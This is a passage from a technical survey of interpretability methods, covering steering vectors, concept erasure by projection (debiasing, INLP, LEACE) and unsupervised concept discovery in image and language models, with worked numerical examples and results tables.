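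Subramani and colleagues published work on steering vectors for language models in 2022, and two methods from 2023 made the approach popular. One, activation addition, subtracts a model's activations for a prompt without the concept from those for a prompt with it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions "love" and "weddings" among the subjects it has been used to steer text towards. The other, contrastive activation addition, averages over two sets of inputs instead, so its steering vector is the difference of means that Martin suggested in 2019 for computing CAVs. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) confirms the match with experiments on image models, in which the language-model method, the pattern-CAV and a faster way of computing CAVs all gave identical results. The paper uses "CAV" for all three and "steering" for interventions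 in both image and language models.

Inference-time intervention, a third method from 2023, steers a model through its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. It ranks the heads by how well a direction in each one detects the concept, then shifts the outputs of the top-ranked heads. Choosing heads this way assumes that a head that detects the concept well is also likely to be a good place to control it.

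Rajaram and colleagues brought steering back to images. They chose 50 random pairs of object classes, computed a difference of means for each pair, and added it to all of LLaVA-Next's image tokens. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, changing the object but keeping the outdoor setting.

The team also tried to steer the image tokens with directions derived from the class names. These worked no better than random vectors, even though the same model processes both words and images. A direction that represents "pizza" in text may therefore not represent it in the activations for a picture.

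### Detection and steering in AxBench

Studies of steering usually covered only a few concepts and seldom compared the method with asking the model for the concept in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many methods on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that contained it, and each method learned from 144 examples.

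The detection test measured how well each method ranked new texts with the concept above texts without it. It included difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense. For the steering test, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and steered its answers towards the concept. A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

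3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but if any of the three is 0, the answer scores 0. An answer that mentions weddings in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
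|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Reading vector | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of additional weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a direction by training it for detection and steering together.

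The linear probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means got more than twice the probe's steering score. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a classifier's weights make a poor direction for intervention. But part of the gap could come from the choice of steering strengths. Wu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and made its strength proportional to the highest score that any test text had on it. A classifier's direction cancels noise, which tends to lower these scores and weaken the steering. The reading vector's result is also a poor guide to how well it could perform with well-matched examples, because the researchers paired the texts at random.

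Sparse autoencoder features provide another test of the link between detection and steering. Wu and colleagues first used the feature whose published label named the concept, then switched to the one that best detected it in the training examples. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Prompting easily won the steering test. Its lead was largest in the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07 and no steering vector scored above 0.63. Stronger steering always made the answers follow the instructions less well. In the earlier layers, it strengthened the concept in the answers only up to a point, then weakened it, much as in the last row of the table of slopes.

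Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting unsurprisingly works well on a model trained to follow instructions. They describe steering as a kind of controlled damage, more useful as a causal test of what a direction represents than in a product. They also argue that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders because the published labels were poor. They relabelled features of the same 9-billion-parameter model by finding those that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. With the new labels, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but still scored below prompting.

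The comparison with LoRA is too favourable, because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the original study instead of running LoRA on their own labels. Those labels were simpler, and prompting did better with them than it had before, so LoRA might have too. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags after filtering for features likely to affect the output, so their result shows that some features steer well but not that a typical one does.

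Both studies also depend on the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly contained the concept but received 0 points for it.

### Directions that work backwards

A direction that detects a concept can suppress that concept when added to the model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the attention heads of three language models, for five concepts that included truthfulness, short-sightedness and an interest in wealth. In one head of Qwen 2.5 14B, the difference of means separated answers that favoured wealth from the others with an AUROC of 0.97. Adding that direction made the model favour wealth less, and the effect grew with every increase in strength.

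Tan and colleagues had already shown that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs. Here, even the average effect over many inputs is the opposite of what was intended, although the direction detects the concept very well.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one head outputs *p* and another outputs *b*. Both are 1 in positive text and 0 in other text, and later layers compute how positive the next words will be as 2*p* − *b*. The second head detects positive sentiment perfectly, but it limits how positive the next words are, so adding 1 to *b* makes them less positive. Adding 1 to both *p* and *b* still raises the total by 1, because *p* has twice the weight. Adding 1 to *p* while subtracting 1 from *b* would raise it by 3.

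Calculating the slope in this example would have shown this, since it is −1 for the second head. Negative slopes are ordinary in TCAV, where they mean that a concept counts against a class. They seem stranger in steering because the concept in the activations and the concept in the output have the same name, so people naturally expect them to rise together.

Torop and colleagues don't claim to know why the real heads behave this way, but they found a sign of it in later layers. They steered one head and measured how the scores of later heads changed on the question alone, before the model generated any text. Ordinary directions tended to raise the later scores, and inverted ones tended to lower them. Using only whether the scores rose or fell, they correctly classified 81% of 90 directions, half of which were inverted.

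They then used the same measurement to correct inference-time intervention by reversing any head that appeared to be inverted. The results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. Without steering, Gemma 3 12B had an average truthfulness score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the original method, steering towards truthfulness left the score at 0.71, and steering away from truthfulness raised it to 0.75. After the correction, steering towards truthfulness raised the score to 0.82, and steering away lowered it to 0.65.

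The 90 directions don't show how common inversion is, because Torop and colleagues searched many heads and kept only the three strongest inverted and three strongest ordinary directions for each model and concept. The improvements are better evidence that inversion matters in practice, because inference-time intervention chooses heads only by how well they detect the concept, and reversing the directions for some of those heads usually helped.

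### Side effects in image models

Steering can also change something other than the intended concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues say that differences of means often mix several subjects and styles. They cite a case in which steering a model towards awareness of gender bias worsened its age bias.

Such effects are easier to measure in image models, where the correct classification is known. Zaigrajew and colleagues took the final activations of three image models and trained a small classifier on them. They then steered by removing the component along a concept's direction instead of adding to it. Their measure of "collateral damage" is

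accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal

on images that don't contain the concept. Removing "wearing a hat" should make no difference to a picture of someone without a hat, so the ideal value is 0.

One test used celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as smiling and baldness. The classifier had to tell whether the person was male, and the researchers removed each of the other 39 attributes in turn. A second test measured how well removal works when the concept is present. It used pictures with a misleading watermark, such as "husky" on a cat, and measured how much of the accuracy lost to the watermark was still missing after removal. The first two columns of figures are for the model DINOv2 and the last two for SigLIP.

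| Direction | Detection of attributes (AUROC) | Collateral damage (percentage points) | Loss remaining, "husky" on cats | Loss remaining, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 | 39% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 49% | 66% |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.62 | 11% | 49% |
| Difference of means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 11% | 19% |
| Reading vector | 0.56 | 2.77 | 4% | 15% |

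AurA weights each unit by how well that unit alone detects the concept. It detected the attributes as well as the difference of means did but caused about a twenty-fifth of the damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that detection scores do not reliably predict side effects.

The difference of means is known to keep everything that differs between the two sets of examples, which fits the damage it caused. If more women than men wear lipstick in the photographs, the direction for "lipstick" also points partly towards "female", and removing it takes away information the classifier needs. The directions for different attributes were very similar. On average, each had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with its closest neighbour, compared with 0.17 for support vector machines.

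The ranking reverses for the watermarks. Each example was a pair of pictures that differed only in the watermark, so little else could affect the difference of means. The reading vector, which also benefits from matched pairs, restored the most accuracy despite being poor at detection. Clean examples seem to matter more for a difference of means or a reading vector than for a classifier, which can learn to ignore some of what the examples share by accident. This helps reconcile these results with those of Pahde and colleagues, who found that the difference of means worked better for intervention when they could compare images with and without the same artefact.

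Even with perfect detection and matched pairs, removing a direction did not always restore the lost accuracy. In another test, the researchers added random noise to pictures, and both the support vector machine and the difference of means detected it without error in SigLIP's activations. Removing the difference of means recovered only 4% of the accuracy lost to the noise, and removing the support vector machine's direction made accuracy slightly worse than the noise alone had. A single direction was enough to recognise a noisy picture, but the noise had evidently also changed the activations a lot in other directions.

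## Removing a concept by projection

A researcher who has a direction for a concept can also try to take the concept out, by subtracting from each activation vector its component along that direction. If *a* is the activation vector and *v* is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

*a* − (*a*·*v*)*v*

Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *a* is (3, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the component of *a* along *v* is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it from *a* leaves (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of the result with *v* is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so nothing remains along *v*, and repeating the operation has no effect. Mathematicians call this operation an orthogonal projection because it moves each point to the nearest point whose dot product with *v* is 0.

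After projection, every input scores 0 along the concept's direction, so a probe that uses only this direction can't distinguish between inputs. But inputs without the concept may not have scored 0 originally. If photographs without stripes averaged 1.5 along the direction for "striped", projection gives every photograph a lower score than a typical photograph without stripes had before. Projection also leaves all the perpendicular directions unchanged, which turned out to be the bigger problem.

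### Debiasing word embeddings

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used projection to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings. Their main embedding, learned from Google News articles, represented each word as 300 numbers. It completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", which gave the paper its title. They credit Schmidt (2015) with a simpler proposal to remove one direction for each of several gendered word pairs.

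They computed the gender direction from ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". A single pair is unreliable because words have other meanings ("man" can also be a verb). They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair and took the first principal component of the ten differences. This component explained most of the variance in the differences. Seven years later, Zou and colleagues computed reading vectors in nearly the same way.

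The method then has two steps. "Neutralize" projects the gender direction out of every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse", and rescales the result to length 1. Words such as "queen" are exempt. The team listed 218 exempt words and trained a classifier to extend the list to the full vocabulary of 3 million, which gave 6,449 exempt words.

"Equalize" adjusts pairs of words that differ in more than gender so that they differ only in gender. Suppose the first of three coordinates is gender, "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and the neutralized "babysit" is (0, 1, 0). "Babysit" still has a dot product of 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather". Equalizing replaces the last two coordinates of both grandparents with their average, (0.4, 0.4), and sets their gender coordinates to 0.82 and −0.82 to keep their lengths at 1. "Grandmother" becomes (0.82,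 0.4, 0.4) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4), so "babysit" has a dot product of 0.4 with each.

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 word pairs that best fitted the pattern "she is to *x* as he is to *y*" and asked ten crowd workers to judge each pair. Before debiasing, 19% of the pairs, including the pair "sewing" and "carpentry", struck at least half the workers as stereotyped. Afterwards, 6% did, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed about the same. The embedding also did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogies.

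The drop in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure nearly guarantees it. The program scored each pair of words *x* and *y* by the cosine similarity between *x* − *y* and "she" − "he". After equalizing, "she" − "he" lies entirely along the gender direction, and the difference between two neutralized words has no component along it. Any pair of neutralized words therefore scores exactly 0 and drops out of the list, whatever else the embedding associates with them.

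### Recovering gender from the other coordinates

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender information that remained after debiasing. They tested the projected embedding and a second one, GN-GloVe, whose training concentrates gender in the last coordinate so that users can discard it. They excluded openly gendered words such as "mother", took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words in the original embedding, and clustered them into two groups without using labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

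| Test | Before projection | After projection | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster matching their bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

A made-up example with two correlated coordinates shows why so much gender information remained after projection. The first coordinate is the gender direction, and the second is another property that is more common in jobs associated with women.

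| Word | Before | After removing the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| Receptionist | (0.6, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Captain | (−0.7, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| Architect | (−0.5, −0.4) | (0, −0.4) |

A cut-off of 0 on the second coordinate still separates the two groups perfectly. "Nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist". Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern among real professions. The number of male-biased words among a profession's nearest neighbours correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after.

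The words they chose make the leak look larger than it would across the whole vocabulary. Suppose the two coordinates follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Their signs then match for 80% of all words, but for 99.6% of words two standard deviations from the average on the first coordinate. Some of the remaining similarity also comes from ordinary meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. They called associations that do come from gender "indirect bias" and proposed a measure of it, but offered only a few encouraging examples as evidence that their method reduced it.

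Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a good measure of a word's bias but doesn't contain all of it, and this main point holds despite both objections. A program that screens job applications can favour men without the word "he" if it can learn from other words that tend to occur with "he".

### Repeating the projection

Gonen and Goldberg then worked on a repair with three colleagues. In *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020), they trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until no linear classifier could do better than guessing. They called this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors it scores as 0.

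After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, and the words no longer formed male and female clusters. Removing just ten directions found this way left a linear classifier with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing the ten differences between hand-picked word pairs. The accuracy of a kernel classifier of the type used in 2019 fell to chance. However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

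Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The number of rounds is poor evidence for this, because INLP removes the direction that is best for detecting the concept, which may not be the direction along which the groups differ. In the earlier two-unit example, where the concept affects only the first unit, the classifier's direction is (0.78, −0.62). Projecting it out leaves one dimension, in which the groups still differ enough for a new classifier to get 68% of inputs right. A second round must remove that dimension too, leaving nothing. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), takes only one round and keeps the second unit, which has the same distribution in both groups.

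*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) confirmed this on real embeddings. A single projection along the difference of means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tried to protect against nonlinear classifiers. It trains a neural network as the probe and uses the probe's gradient to move each vector towards the decision boundary, so the direction can differ for each vector.

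### Amnesic probing

Some of the same researchers, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a model relies on a property, by removing the property and measuring how much worse the model performs. They studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. They removed six grammatical and related properties from its last layer, which has 768 units, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

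| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
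| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Broad parts of speech clearly mattered, because removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing 264 random directions. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. For broad parts of speech, this restored the lost accuracy, which suggests that INLP had removed little else that the model needed.

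The result for grammatical links is much less convincing. Removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model, and accuracy reached only 73.8% when the labels were put back. The finding about phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues report no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but with only six properties they could easily have missed a moderate one.

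### LEACE and what it guarantees

INLP removed so many directions that it was hard to know what had caused the damage. In *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", a team from EleutherAI, Bar-Ilan University and other institutions worked out the smallest change that stops linear classifiers from detecting a concept. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. For a yes-or-no concept, removing one direction, the difference between the two class means, is therefore enough.

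There is still a choice about how much to subtract from each input. For a yes-or-no concept, the LEACE formula reduces to

*x* − [*f*·(*x* − *m*)]*p*

where *m* is the average of all inputs, *p* is the difference of means and *f* is the filter from the earlier discussion of classifiers, scaled so that *f*·*p* = 1. LEACE thus measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

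In the two-unit example with equally common groups, *m* is (1, 0), *p* is (2, 0) and *f* is (0.5, −0.4). The average input with the concept, (2, 0), and the average input without it, (0, 0), both become (1, 0). An input at (2, 1) moves only to (1.8, 1), because its second unit is also above average, so noise probably explains most of the excess in the first. Setting the first unit to its average in every input would also equalise the group averages, but the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1.36.

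In a repeat of the test on parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some information that a linear classifier could use, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The choice of method also changed where removal did the most damage, from layer 6 with INLP to layer 11 with LEACE, which had little effect before layer 8.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose inputs without a concept always score 0 on some direction, while inputs with it score −1 or 1 equally often. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and no linear classifier can separate them, but a rule that ignores the sign classifies every input correctly. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear and could apply such a rule. *LEACE* suggests that it may be impossible to block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail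 how the data arose.

The guarantee also holds only for the population as a whole, not for groups within it. The team used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then measured how much a profession classifier's accuracy differed between women and men in the same profession. Removal reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised it to 0.158.

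### Projection while the model runs

Directional ablation applies the same subtraction to a language model's activations as it processes a text. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* used it to test whether a model relies on its sentiment direction to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Removing the direction eliminated 76% of the model's accuracy above chance. For example, if guessing gives 50% accuracy, a model that started at 90% would fall to about 60%.

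Removing the direction only at commas eliminated 36%. Commas carry no sentiment themselves, so the model had apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding words there. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that a model stored whether a claim was true at the full stop. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that chat models' refusal of harmful requests also depends heavily on one direction.

This evidence is in one respect stronger than the 2016 evidence from word embeddings, because the sentiment researchers measured the model's behavior, while Bolukbasi and colleagues measured associations along the direction they had just removed. A large loss of accuracy shows that the model was using something along the removed direction, provided that removing random directions lowers accuracy less.

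A small loss is harder to interpret. Unlike a debiased word embedding, which is a fixed table of numbers, a language model keeps computing after an ablation, and its later layers can rebuild what the researcher removed. Suppose a token's activation vector is (2, 2), where the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is a correlated property, such as whether the text contains a complaint. Ablation changes the vector to (0, 2). If the next layer adds half the second coordinate to the first, the vector becomes (1, 2), which restores half the sentiment score. Removing the direction after every layer keeps the score at 0, but later layers can still use the second coordinate directly. They can also copy sentiment from other tokens, unless the researcher ablates those as well.

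Later parts of a model may also compensate for the removal by contributing more than usual, which researchers call the "Hydra effect". Zaigrajew and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests on image models by intervening only on the final activations.

*LEACE* introduces a procedure called concept scrubbing to deal with later layers rebuilding an erased concept. The procedure applies LEACE to the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, fits LEACE again there, and continues to the last layer. Each edit changes the activations in later layers, so directions computed on the unedited model, though simpler to fit, might no longer be the right ones.

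They tested it by removing parts of speech from seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An older method that ignores correlations between units raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting from token frequencies alone. Using only the older method would have made parts of speech seem much more important than they are. But part of speech is a very broad property, and the team called for tests on narrower concepts.

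### One direction or several

Gonen and Goldberg's result implies that a concept can survive in directions that nobody removed, and that a measure based on the removed direction can't detect it. Researchers who specialise in concept erasure acted on both lessons within a year. Language-model researchers more broadly have applied them unevenly. The 2025 survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues gives the projection formula with a single reading vector. It warns that an intervention may damage other representations and that several interventions may reinforce or cancel one another, but these are different problems from leaving some of the target concept behind. By 2026, however, Barez and colleagues allowed for representations that occupy several subspaces.

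The clearest recent tests of removal come from image models. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that some linear methods separated concepts as well as nonlinear classifiers did. But one direction did not contain the whole concept in their experiment with noisy pictures, where removing the direction of a perfect detector hardly helped.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) examines what LEACE leaves behind within subgroups. In one case, hospitals share the activations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the two are strongly associated. The table below uses invented numbers to show the average value of one remaining coordinate after erasure.

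| Diagnosis | With a chest tube | Without a chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0 (80 patients) | −3 (20 patients) |
| No collapsed lung | 5 (20 patients) | 2 (80 patients) |

The average score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 for patients with a tube and 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1 for patients without one. The averages match, so LEACE has nothing left to remove. Within each diagnosis, however, the score is 3 higher for patients with a tube, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to tell who has one.

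He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If the task and the hidden attribute are associated, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear information about the diagnosis. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs and found leakage within subgroups in all four. They found it again in the X-rays. An attacker who ignored the diagnosis did worse at detecting chest tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so the data would have passed an ordinary check.

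They also warn against testing LEACE with a linear probe on the same data used to fit LEACE. LEACE is built so that the probe must fail on that data, so the failure is not evidence of how a probe would perform on data from new patients. The 2016 analogy test had the same flaw.

Their remedy is to equalise the averages within each diagnosis and leave the overall difference alone. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier for collapsed lungs had lost under LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed about as low. Ravfogel and colleagues had already described the problem in 2020, using the example of a dataset in which gender is hidden overall but detectable among nurses. In their classifier experiments, they trained each round of INLP on people from one randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues added the proof, a one-step formula and a way to predict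 from the original data how much the ordinary method will reduce accuracy.

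## Discovering concepts without labels

In TCAV, steering and erasure, researchers choose the concept first, so they find only what they thought to look for. Someone studying how a classifier recognises basketball might collect pictures of balls, hoops and wooden floors but overlook shirts. Collecting examples also takes time, and no list covers everything a network could have learned. Kim and colleagues ended their paper on TCAV by suggesting that future work could identify concepts automatically.

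### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, proposed a method for this called ACE. (Been Kim was one of the co-authors.) It needs images of one class but no concept labels:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its activation vector in a late layer.
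3. Group the vectors into 25 clusters with k-means, which looks for 25 centres that keep the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre small.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and discard clusters that have few members or come from only a few images.
5. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

The team applied ACE to 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The team checked 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

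Thirty people also tried to find the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. Participants agreed less on names. When they described a concept in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

The odd-one-out test is fairly easy to pass, because ACE shows only the segments nearest each centre. Fifty images yield 7,250 segments, and the method keeps at most 1,000, so it discards at least 86%, including most of the doubtful cases.

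Another experiment tested whether the concepts were enough for the network to recognise a class. The researchers pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, although the objects no longer had their normal structure.

ACE can find only concepts that appear as a patch of pixels, and it sometimes returns near-duplicates. It listed calm, wavy and shiny sea as three concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network represented them differently or the clustering had split a single concept.

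### Concepts that add up

A cluster is also a crude description of an activation vector, because each segment belongs to one cluster or to none. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody could measure how much information ACE lost, because there was no good way to recover a prediction from its concepts.

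Their method, ICE, describes each activation vector as a sum of concepts. It stacks the vectors from every position in a convolutional layer as the rows of a matrix, then approximates each row as a weighted sum of a few directions. Neither the weights nor the directions can contain negative numbers. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which suits layers that end in a ReLU because their outputs are never negative. Olah and colleagues had already used NMF in 2018 to display the contents of an image network.

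Adding up the weighted directions gives approximate activations, which the researcher can feed into the rest of the network to see whether the prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts per class, replacing the real activations with approximations from NMF or PCA lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

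The ICE paper applies the method to the last convolutional layer. In ResNet50, only an average over positions and a linear classifier follow this layer. If *w* holds the classifier's weights for "zebra" and *v* is a concept's direction, raising the concept's average strength by 1 changes the zebra output by exactly *v*·*w* for any image. In earlier layers, the effect can differ from image to image.

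To test whether people could understand the concepts, the team showed 157 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region matched. Example images illustrated each concept. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
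| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The researchers left out participants who scored below 20%, which raises all the figures somewhat. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA, which preserved the predictions best, was thus the hardest for people to understand. With the two ImageNet networks, participants' confidence didn't reflect this difficulty. In the first row, it averaged 78% for both NMF and PCA, though participants were right about twice as often with NMF. With the birds, they were clearly less confident with PCA (61%) than with NMF (80%).

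CRAFT is a later method that also uses NMF. According to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), it first averages the activations over positions, so its concepts don't depend on where something is in the image. CRAFT ranks the concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each concept's strength. If a concept is too broad, CRAFT can factorise it again in an earlier layer.

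### One equation for several methods

Fel and colleagues showed that these methods are versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning. Let *A* be a matrix with one row for each activation vector and one column for each unit. The task is to find two smaller matrices, *U* and *V*, such that

*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ

with the smallest possible total squared error. Each column of *V* is a concept's direction, and together they form the dictionary. Each row of *U* contains the codes for one input, or how much of each direction to add. The methods differ in what they allow *U* and *V* to be.

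| Method | Constraint | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of *U* is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Every input gets exactly one concept |
| PCA | The columns of *V* have length 1 and are perpendicular | Most codes are non-zero, and many are negative |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | *U* and *V* contain no negative numbers | Concepts can only add to one another |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A neural network computes *U* from *A*, with at most *K* non-zero codes per row | A few concepts from a large dictionary describe each input |

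The constraints matter because the product doesn't determine the two factors. Any invertible mixing of the directions in *V* can be undone in *U*, leaving *UV*ᵀ unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two units, and three patches of a photograph produce the activations (2, 0) for eyes, (0, 2) for a mouth and (2, 2) for both. NMF with two directions has to find (1, 0) and (0, 1), because no other non-negative pair can produce all three patches. PCA finds the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). It reconstructs the patches just as well, but its concepts are "eyes plus mouth" and "eyes minus mouth". K-means with two clusters has to give two different patches the same description. With three clusters it reconstructs all three patches, but treats "both" as a third concept, unrelated to the other two.

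Fel and colleagues measured the same trade-offs on three real networks, using ten classes from ImageNet. These are the results for ResNet50. The last column shows how much the directions changed across different subsets of the images, and lower is better.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Codes equal to zero | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
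| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

They favour NMF as a compromise. PCA has a further weakness for discovery because it picks out the directions in which the data vary most. If every picture of a dog shows the dog's head, the head contributes little variation, and PCA may miss it.

### From word embeddings to sparse autoencoders

Language researchers were factorising vectors before ACE. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues turned ordinary word embeddings into longer vectors that were mostly zeros, and found that people could interpret the new coordinates more easily. Arora and colleagues then argued that the embedding of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings, such as "tie" the garment and "tie" the drawn match. They recovered the meanings with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, using only a few for each word. SPINE, from 2017, took a similar approach with an autoencoder,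 a network that learns to reproduce its own input.

A word embedding is the same in every sentence, while a transformer's activations depend on the context. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to BERT's activations. Some of the directions they found distinguished between meanings of the same word. Others, in later layers, responded to patterns across longer stretches of text.

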